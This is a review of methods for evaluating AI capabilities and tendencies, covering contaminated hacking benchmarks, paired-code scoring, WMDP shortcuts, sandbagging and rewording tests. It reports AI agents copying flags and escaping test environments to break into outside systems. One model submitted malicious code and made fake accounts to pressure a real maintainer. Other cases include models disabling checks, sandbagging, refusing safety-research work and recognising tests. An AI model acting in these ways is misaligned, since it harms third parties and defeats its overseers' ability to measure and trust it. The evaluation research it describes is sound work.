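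Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, found a larger effect when they gave an agent a web search tool. The agent's success rate on 180 old competition exercises rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or about 62 more successes across three models. According to the records, the agent tried to copy a flag or use a published solution in 71 cases, which could account for the whole improvement. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

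Cheating can itself reveal a dangerous capability. A model that breaks into another system to cheat on a test demonstrates hacking skill, even though its score would be poor evidence of skill at the test's tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models obtained information that helped them cheat. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an agent entered a third-party system because the system held information related to *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built from known flaws in real software.

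### Entering competitions that are still running

Testers can avoid both memorized and published solutions by entering a model in a live competition, where the exercises are new. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to do this. All the agents share one team account so that they don't crowd the public scoreboard. A program between the agents and the competition keeps a separate record for each agent and forwards only the first correct flag for each exercise. The other agents still see that exercise as unsolved.

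Three models, all now old, averaged a 6.3% success rate with two agent programs in five competitions in 2025, compared with 14.4% on the old exercises. The models ranked in the same order on both, but three models would do so by chance one time in six.

The difference could come from contamination or from harder exercises, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. Public ratings suggest that the old and new competitions were about equally difficult, but the ratings apply to whole competitions, not to individual exercises. Matching exercises by the share of human teams that solved them would give a better comparison.

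Lee and colleagues also told one agent not to use any earlier knowledge of the old exercises, and its successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They take this as a sign of contamination. But the instruction may also have kept the models from using legitimate knowledge, and Lee and colleagues did not test it on the live exercises, where there was no solution to remember.

Live competitions also provide human scores on the same new tasks. Anthropic says it entered Claude in seven, including a qualifying round in February 2025 where it placed 10th of 28 teams at defending a network. But people publish solutions afterwards, so the exercises are no longer a clean test for later models.

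A tester could combine the two methods by making private variants of the exercises before the competition ends and running a current model on both versions. At that point the model can't have memorized either version, so any gap between its scores reflects a difference in difficulty. If a later model has a larger gap, memory of the published originals is a likely cause.

Another option is to plant new flaws in real software. *CWE-bench* (2026) does this because the fixes for publicly known flaws may already be in the training data. Its 250 tasks require agents to find and repair flaws without hints.

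### Flawed code and its repaired version

Some tests of flaw-finding pair a function that has a security flaw with the repaired version of the same function. These pairs differ in the opposite way from isomorphic variants, because most of the text stays the same but the correct answer changes, as in the hard edits of *MATH-Perturb*.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) used such pairs to examine a common score called F1. This is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of flawed functions that cause an alarm. A model that raises an alarm on everything catches every flaw, and half of its alarms are correct, so its F1 is 0.67. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.672. It raised an alarm on both functions in 81.9% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 11.1%.

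Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model raised an alarm on both functions. Its correlation with how often the model judged both correctly was 0.16, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Counting correct pairs is better but still misleading. A model that ignores the code and flags each function as flawed with probability *p* would judge both functions correctly in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs, which is 25% when *p* is one half. That score would beat 65 of the 68 models in the study. But the model would get both wrong equally often, clearing the flawed function and flagging the repaired one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract these reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives such a model a net score of zero.

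| Model | F1 | Both correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 11.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 25.4% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 17.7% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 20.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was not distinguishable from zero. These models might still be useful to an attacker. The test presented each function in isolation, though some flaws are only apparent from the surrounding program, and it gave the models no tools, which an attacker could provide. For half of the pairs, the labels came from the history of code changes, not from running the code, and nobody measured how well people would do.

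Including repaired versions of the flawed functions would improve a variant test of flaw-finding. If a tester uses only flawed functions and renames their identifiers, a model that always reports a flaw gets every version right and shows no gap between originals and variants. If the tester also includes the repaired functions, renames them in the same way, and subtracts false alarms from correct detections, that model scores zero on both the originals and the variants.

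### Removing shortcuts from a biology test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to dangerous work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its designers left out information they considered too sensitive to publish. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the longest option gives the right answer to 46% of the 1,273 biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing.

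The researchers then showed three models only the answer options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. They are unlikely to have memorized the test, because the highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends before WMDP's publication. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly.

Next they compared models that they had trained from scratch, with and without filters that removed text about dangerous biology from the training data.

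| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Removing the shortcut questions lowered the unfiltered model's score by 9.6 points, about a third of its margin over guessing. The finding about the filters still held, because they removed roughly half of the margin over guessing with or without those questions.

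The filtered models might have done worse because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 100,000 other multiple-choice items. Both gained about 2 points, so lack of practice explains little of the difference. When the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the models the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

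However, the shorter test may understate what a model knows. Balepur and colleagues point out that models can also answer from the options alone by using the skills the test is meant to measure. Testers should report scores on both the full and shorter tests, because underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it.

A low score can also be falsely reassuring if the model was tested without access to outside information. The filtered models did well on similar questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so web search could restore much of what filtering removed.

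Success on written questions may not carry over to laboratory work either. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 people found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a task with several stages.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends testing agents on the separate steps of a pathway to harm and using a program to check their output. Small differences in success rate matter more in such a sequence. If a pathway has six independent steps and the agent gets one try at each, success rates of 95% and 90% per step give overall rates of 74% and 53%.

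### Refusal and sandbagging

Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones removes the clues in the options, but it can make a model refuse. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, put WMDP questions to two small models in both formats. The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on those they never refused. A tester who looked only at open-ended accuracy could mistake refusals for a lack of knowledge.

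The instruction to answer with a letter was the main trigger for refusals, so a fair comparison of the two formats should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Refusal probably doesn't explain the low scores on flawed and repaired code. Cichoń and Dmitruk included eight models that other developers had modified to remove refusals. In seven cases, the net score stayed within 3.5 points of the unmodified model's.

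Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate mistake looks like a real one. Suppose a model can solve 80% of both the original tasks and the variants, but deliberately fails half of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of the originals and 50% of the variants, it will score 44% on the originals and 60% on the variants. A clearly higher score on equally hard variants is therefore a warning sign. But, as with cheating, there is no gap if the model recognizes both equally often. Memory of the originals could also raise the model's score on them and hide the gap.

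Another check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks, since a sudden improvement would suggest that it already had the skill. This might not work on a model that resists the training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) uses models built around the WMDP biology questions to study whether language models can learn to resist training.

One clear success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, so testers should base their estimate of danger on the variant where the model does best. They should then test the model on that variant again, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

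### What developers and governments report

Government evaluators have had some part in research on variants of dangerous tasks. Harry Coppock of the UK AI Security Institute is one of the seven researchers behind Evolve-CTF. But the system cards developers published with new models in 2026 do not appear to report variant gaps for dangerous capabilities, though developers may measure these gaps privately.

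Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses variants to test an ordinary skill, comparing scores on original and rewritten questions about scientific charts. According to the summary *Benchmark Contamination*, all the models did slightly better on the rewritten questions. For hacking, Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead reports results from several separate tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Agreement between such tests is useful evidence, but it can't show how much of any one score comes from memory.

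Some developers still use the original questions unchanged. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives scores on all 408 WMDP chemistry questions in their multiple-choice form. The developer could identify the questions with shortcuts by showing a few models only the answer options, a method that worked in biology, and then report a second score without writing new questions.

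## Variants in tests of behavioural tendencies

Changing who sells the eggs in the duck problem doesn't change the arithmetic, so a model that can do the arithmetic should solve every version. In a propensity evaluation, however, some changes to the situation should change what the model does. A good agent takes more care when people could get hurt, and may do some things only with permission. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls testing whether models will misbehave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what they can do.

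### Which changes should not matter

Suppose a model has to make a furniture shop's sales program pass 12 automatic checks. The last check needs a data file that is missing, so the model can't pass it honestly. It can tell the user this, or disable the check and report that everything works. The tester records how often the model disables the check, then tries three edits to the task.

| Edit | Should a good agent act differently? |
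|---|---|
| The shop sells lamps instead of furniture | No |
| The user adds that the last check is out of date and the model may remove it | Yes |
| The user adds that the program is a practice exercise that nobody will use | People disagree |

If the model disables the check in 10% of runs with the furniture shop and 40% with the lamp shop, its behaviour depends on a detail that should make no difference. If the rate rises from 10% to 95% when the user permits disabling the check, the model is behaving well. A model that stayed at 10% in every version would have no variant gap, but it would be ignoring the user's permission.

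The practice exercise is harder to judge. Disabling the check does less damage if nobody will rely on the sales figures, so some people would accept a model doing it more often. Others would object that the user still wants to know whether the program works, and that a model can be wrong about whether a task is only an exercise. More runs can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the model should behave. A tester should write down the expected effect of each edit in advance and report disputed edits separately.

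Some edits look like layout changes but affect who has authority. Moving an instruction from the operator's system prompt to the user's message keeps its wording, but a user may not be entitled to give it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a test question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer and, where authority mattered, the setting established who had it. Kaplan alone checked the questions against these criteria. Several independent reviewers would give better evidence that an answer is beyond dispute.

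### Twenty-six ways to reword an alignment test

In July 2026, a small team spent five days testing whether rewording changes the results of alignment tests. They took two prompts from a test of honesty, two from a test of whether a model tries to persuade people, and three from their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini reworded each prompt in 26 ways, from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing. Fourteen models answered each original prompt 20 times and each reworded version four times, and other models scored the answers.

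The team expected more capable models to be less affected and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found neither pattern. Effects that appeared in one model usually did not appear in other models or in the other tests.

The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy scores. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. With 26 rewordings and three tests, there were 78 combinations, so one clear result could be due to chance. Earlier research had found that hypothetical framing can get models past their safeguards, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, Nayan and colleagues found that the framing hardly changed average compliance with harmful requests.

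The inconsistent results are weak evidence that rewording makes no difference, because the study could detect only very large effects. For a model that is honest half the time, a test with two base prompts compares 40 answers to the originals with eight to a reworded version. The standard error is √(0.25/40 + 0.25/8), or about 19 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is about 54 points. Results were clearer on the sycophancy test, perhaps because it had an extra prompt and a continuous score. On that test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeating the same prompt did.

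### Measuring whether a model has changed

The equivalence problem is easier when the tester compares two versions of a model on the same questions. If one paraphrase makes a selfish answer more likely, it does so for both versions, so much of the effect cancels out. Kaplan used this approach to measure disposition drift, a change in a model's tendencies after further training or under new settings.

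Two of Kaplan's three question sets have 30 base questions with six paraphrases each. One of these tests whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and the other tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, without paraphrases. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan treats the base question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of evidence.

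Before looking for drift, Kaplan ran a null test in which each model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the first set of questions, 2 of the 40 confidence intervals excluded zero, the number expected with 95% intervals.

Kaplan then created drift on purpose by further training copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from copy to copy. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers about resources and influence, compared with a copy trained only on correct medical advice.

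| Share of harmful answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

For results that show no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the copy trained on 75% harmful answers, the bound with reasoning on is ±3 points. That is within the ±5 points Kaplan used as a reference for a negligible change, though Kaplan did not fix this margin before measuring. The same copy gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off, so a tester who measured it only with reasoning on could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the training had done little.

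One setting exposed this change, although six paraphrases of every question did not. An equivalence bound therefore applies only to the conditions tested. The training examples contained no written reasoning, so the training may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, hid most of the drift at 75%.

Two AI judges gave the questions an average score of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests, but nearly all of them did, so this shows little about how the models would behave in natural conversations. The questions are also in chat form and often ask a model what it would do without giving it the means to do it. An incident at UK AISI suggests that the difference between being asked about an action and being able to take it matters.

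### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In the most serious run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people use). It submitted malicious code to a real project unrelated to the exercise and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI found no real-world harm (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. This is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

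Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue. Another model simulated the responses from websites and software, so nothing reached the real internet.

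In every version, the researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They made up to 16 further edits, including statements that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, and that the attack would affect real people. They ran 25 attempts with each even number of edits from 0 to 16.

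The edits did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 applied, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the maintainer alone and undo its earlier actions, it continued in 3 of 25.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack at the same point in the task, with the same summary. After about four edits, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model attacked even though it had the information it needed to give the right answer.

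A gap of zero was reassuring in the arithmetic experiments, but here the edits should have changed the model's behaviour, so it failed by behaving the same way, as with the hard edits in *MATH-Perturb*.

Some of the edits also made the attack less useful. One stated that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack would not reach the flag. This makes Mythos 5's persistence harder to explain as a calculated choice to win at any cost. But if another model stopped after the combined edits, a tester could not tell whether it stopped to protect the maintainer or because the attack had become pointless. The tester could separate these reasons by changing the harm and the usefulness independently, which gives four versions of the task.

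The summary may also have pushed the model toward continuing. Even after the edits, the summary contained detailed notes on the attack and listed submitting code to the project as a next step. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on targets would normally come from the operator or user, not from the model's own notes. Their count of continued attacks also includes runs where the model only prepared an attack. These points could affect the exact rates, but they don't explain why the model attacked when it could state that the attack would harm a real person.

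### Asking the question another way

Other models had the same inconsistency as Mythos 5. In the main comparison, six of seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people, while the seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

The size of the gap between models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model can be unsure whether the maintainer is real and still think that attacking could hurt someone. So testers who compare a model's answers with its actions need to vary the question as well as the scenario.

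Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The attacks were therefore not limited to one transcript.

A low attack rate did not always reflect restraint, however. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their written reasoning mostly attributed this to practical obstacles. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on a route because it could not create an account. An edit that made accounts easier to create could raise these models' attack rates without making them more willing to attack. For a fair comparison, the variants need to make misbehavior equally easy, just as variants of an arithmetic problem need to be equally hard.

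### Sorting runs by what the model believed

In the replay, the researchers chose what information the model received, so the drop from 25 attacks to 3 must be due to the added section or to chance, and chance is very unlikely. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study made a weaker comparison. It gave models a chance to blackmail someone in a simulated company, then compared runs in which the model stated that it thought the scenario was real with runs in which it stated that it thought it was a test.

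Nobody assigned these beliefs, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model might comment on realism mainly in runs where it considers its options at length, and considering them for longer might itself change what it does. The comment could also result from the decision, if the model makes it to justify what it was already going to do.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this second problem. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, they asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence did not support this change. Opus 5, which judged the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing its reasoning, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

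The model's reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the project was staged. Such files contain instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and many human programmers have them.

If someone sorted these answers by stated belief, attacks would seem to go with the belief that the target was fake. That wouldn't show that the belief caused the attack, because the attack may have at least partly influenced the belief. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the information at random, as peralice did by adding one line about a benchmark, though an added line may change more than the model's belief.

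### Comparing tests with real use

A tester can also check whether a simulated task resembles real ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with logs of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarized the tasks in the logs and reran them in a simulation. They also wrote scenarios that gave a model working at an AI company a chance to sabotage safety research.

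| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Staff logs | The same tasks, run again |
| Chances to sabotage research | None available | Test scenarios |

The two cells in the first row use the same tasks, so comparing them tests how realistic the environment is. Models were given one transcript of each type and had to pick the one that came from a test. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

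A model that does worse than chance, say by being wrong 60% of the time, is detecting some difference between tests and real work but classifying it the wrong way round. UK AISI's staff build tests of AI models, so their real work may look unusually similar to a test. Logs from an ordinary software company would be a useful second comparison.

The models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than the staff logs, often because the stakes were so high. A better simulation might not prevent this. If the company's real work included equally sensitive tasks, models would be suspicious of those too, and the test would still represent real use. If such tasks rarely occur outside tests, suspicion is reasonable, and the tester can't remove it without changing the situation being tested.

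Souly and colleagues built their scenarios from four parts that they could change separately: the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether the research would change the model itself, and whether a user was present. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, all now old, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview, often refused to help. Replacing safety-related purposes with ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics, greatly reduced the refusals. Changing whether the research would affect the model itself made no overall difference, so reluctance to help alter themselves does not explain the models' overall refusal rate, although some refusals mentioned it. The original scenarios alone might have suggested that explanation.

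Companies can also take realistic tasks from their own traffic. OpenAI has used simulations based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast misaligned behavior. Such tests have roughly the same mix of tasks as real use, but most ordinary tasks offer little opportunity for serious misbehavior.

Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the tasks were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence even when the model states that nothing is real.

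### How many runs a rare behavior needs

Claude Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs across the 100 simulated exercises. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of no attempts in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%. In general, if a behavior never occurs in *n* independent runs, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no cases. At that rate, an agent that handled a million similar tasks a day would misbehave 100 times a day on average.

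It takes even more runs to tell two low rates apart. With separate runs of each version, the number needed for 80% power is

*n* = 2.80² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 0.4% and 0.9% | About 4,000 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |

Kaplan uses the first pair as an example because published rates of misalignment in open models are often below 1%. The calculation assumes independent answers, but in Kaplan's data, answers to paraphrases were similar, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise 2,300 to about 7,000.

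Repeating a few scenarios many times is particularly risky when testing for rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves every time in one in every 20 possible scenarios and never in the others. A tester who picks ten scenarios at random and runs each 30 times has a 60% chance of missing the problem, despite making 300 runs. The 300 runs of Opus 5.5 covered 100 scenarios three times each, so they would almost certainly have included at least one of the bad scenarios in this example.

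Testers need fewer runs if they choose situations that make misbehaviour more common. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes less than a tenth as many runs as distinguishing 1% from 2%. But an edit that changes the rate under strong pressure may not change it in ordinary work, and a high rate under pressure is weak evidence of how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary work.

### From variants to a rate in real use

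Testers can base their estimate of a dangerous capability on the variant where the model does best, but they can't estimate the overall rate of a tendency from one variant, because that rate depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose a model disables checks in 0.1% of tasks that it can complete honestly and in 20% of tasks that it can't. If 2% of real tasks are ones it can't complete honestly, its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give about 10%.

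Tests with variants can estimate the 0.1% and 20% figures and show whether they change with permission, stakes or the type of shop, but the 2% figure has to come from data on real use. A single clear case of misbehaviour proves that the model sometimes acts that way. A long run of good behaviour is evidence of a low rate only in situations like those tested, and only if the model would act the same way outside a test.

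That last condition is hard to check for the models that look best. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the simulated exercises, but they also recognized much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had better tendencies or were better at spotting the test. Versions of the exercise that the newer models recognize as a test less often could help separate these two explanations.
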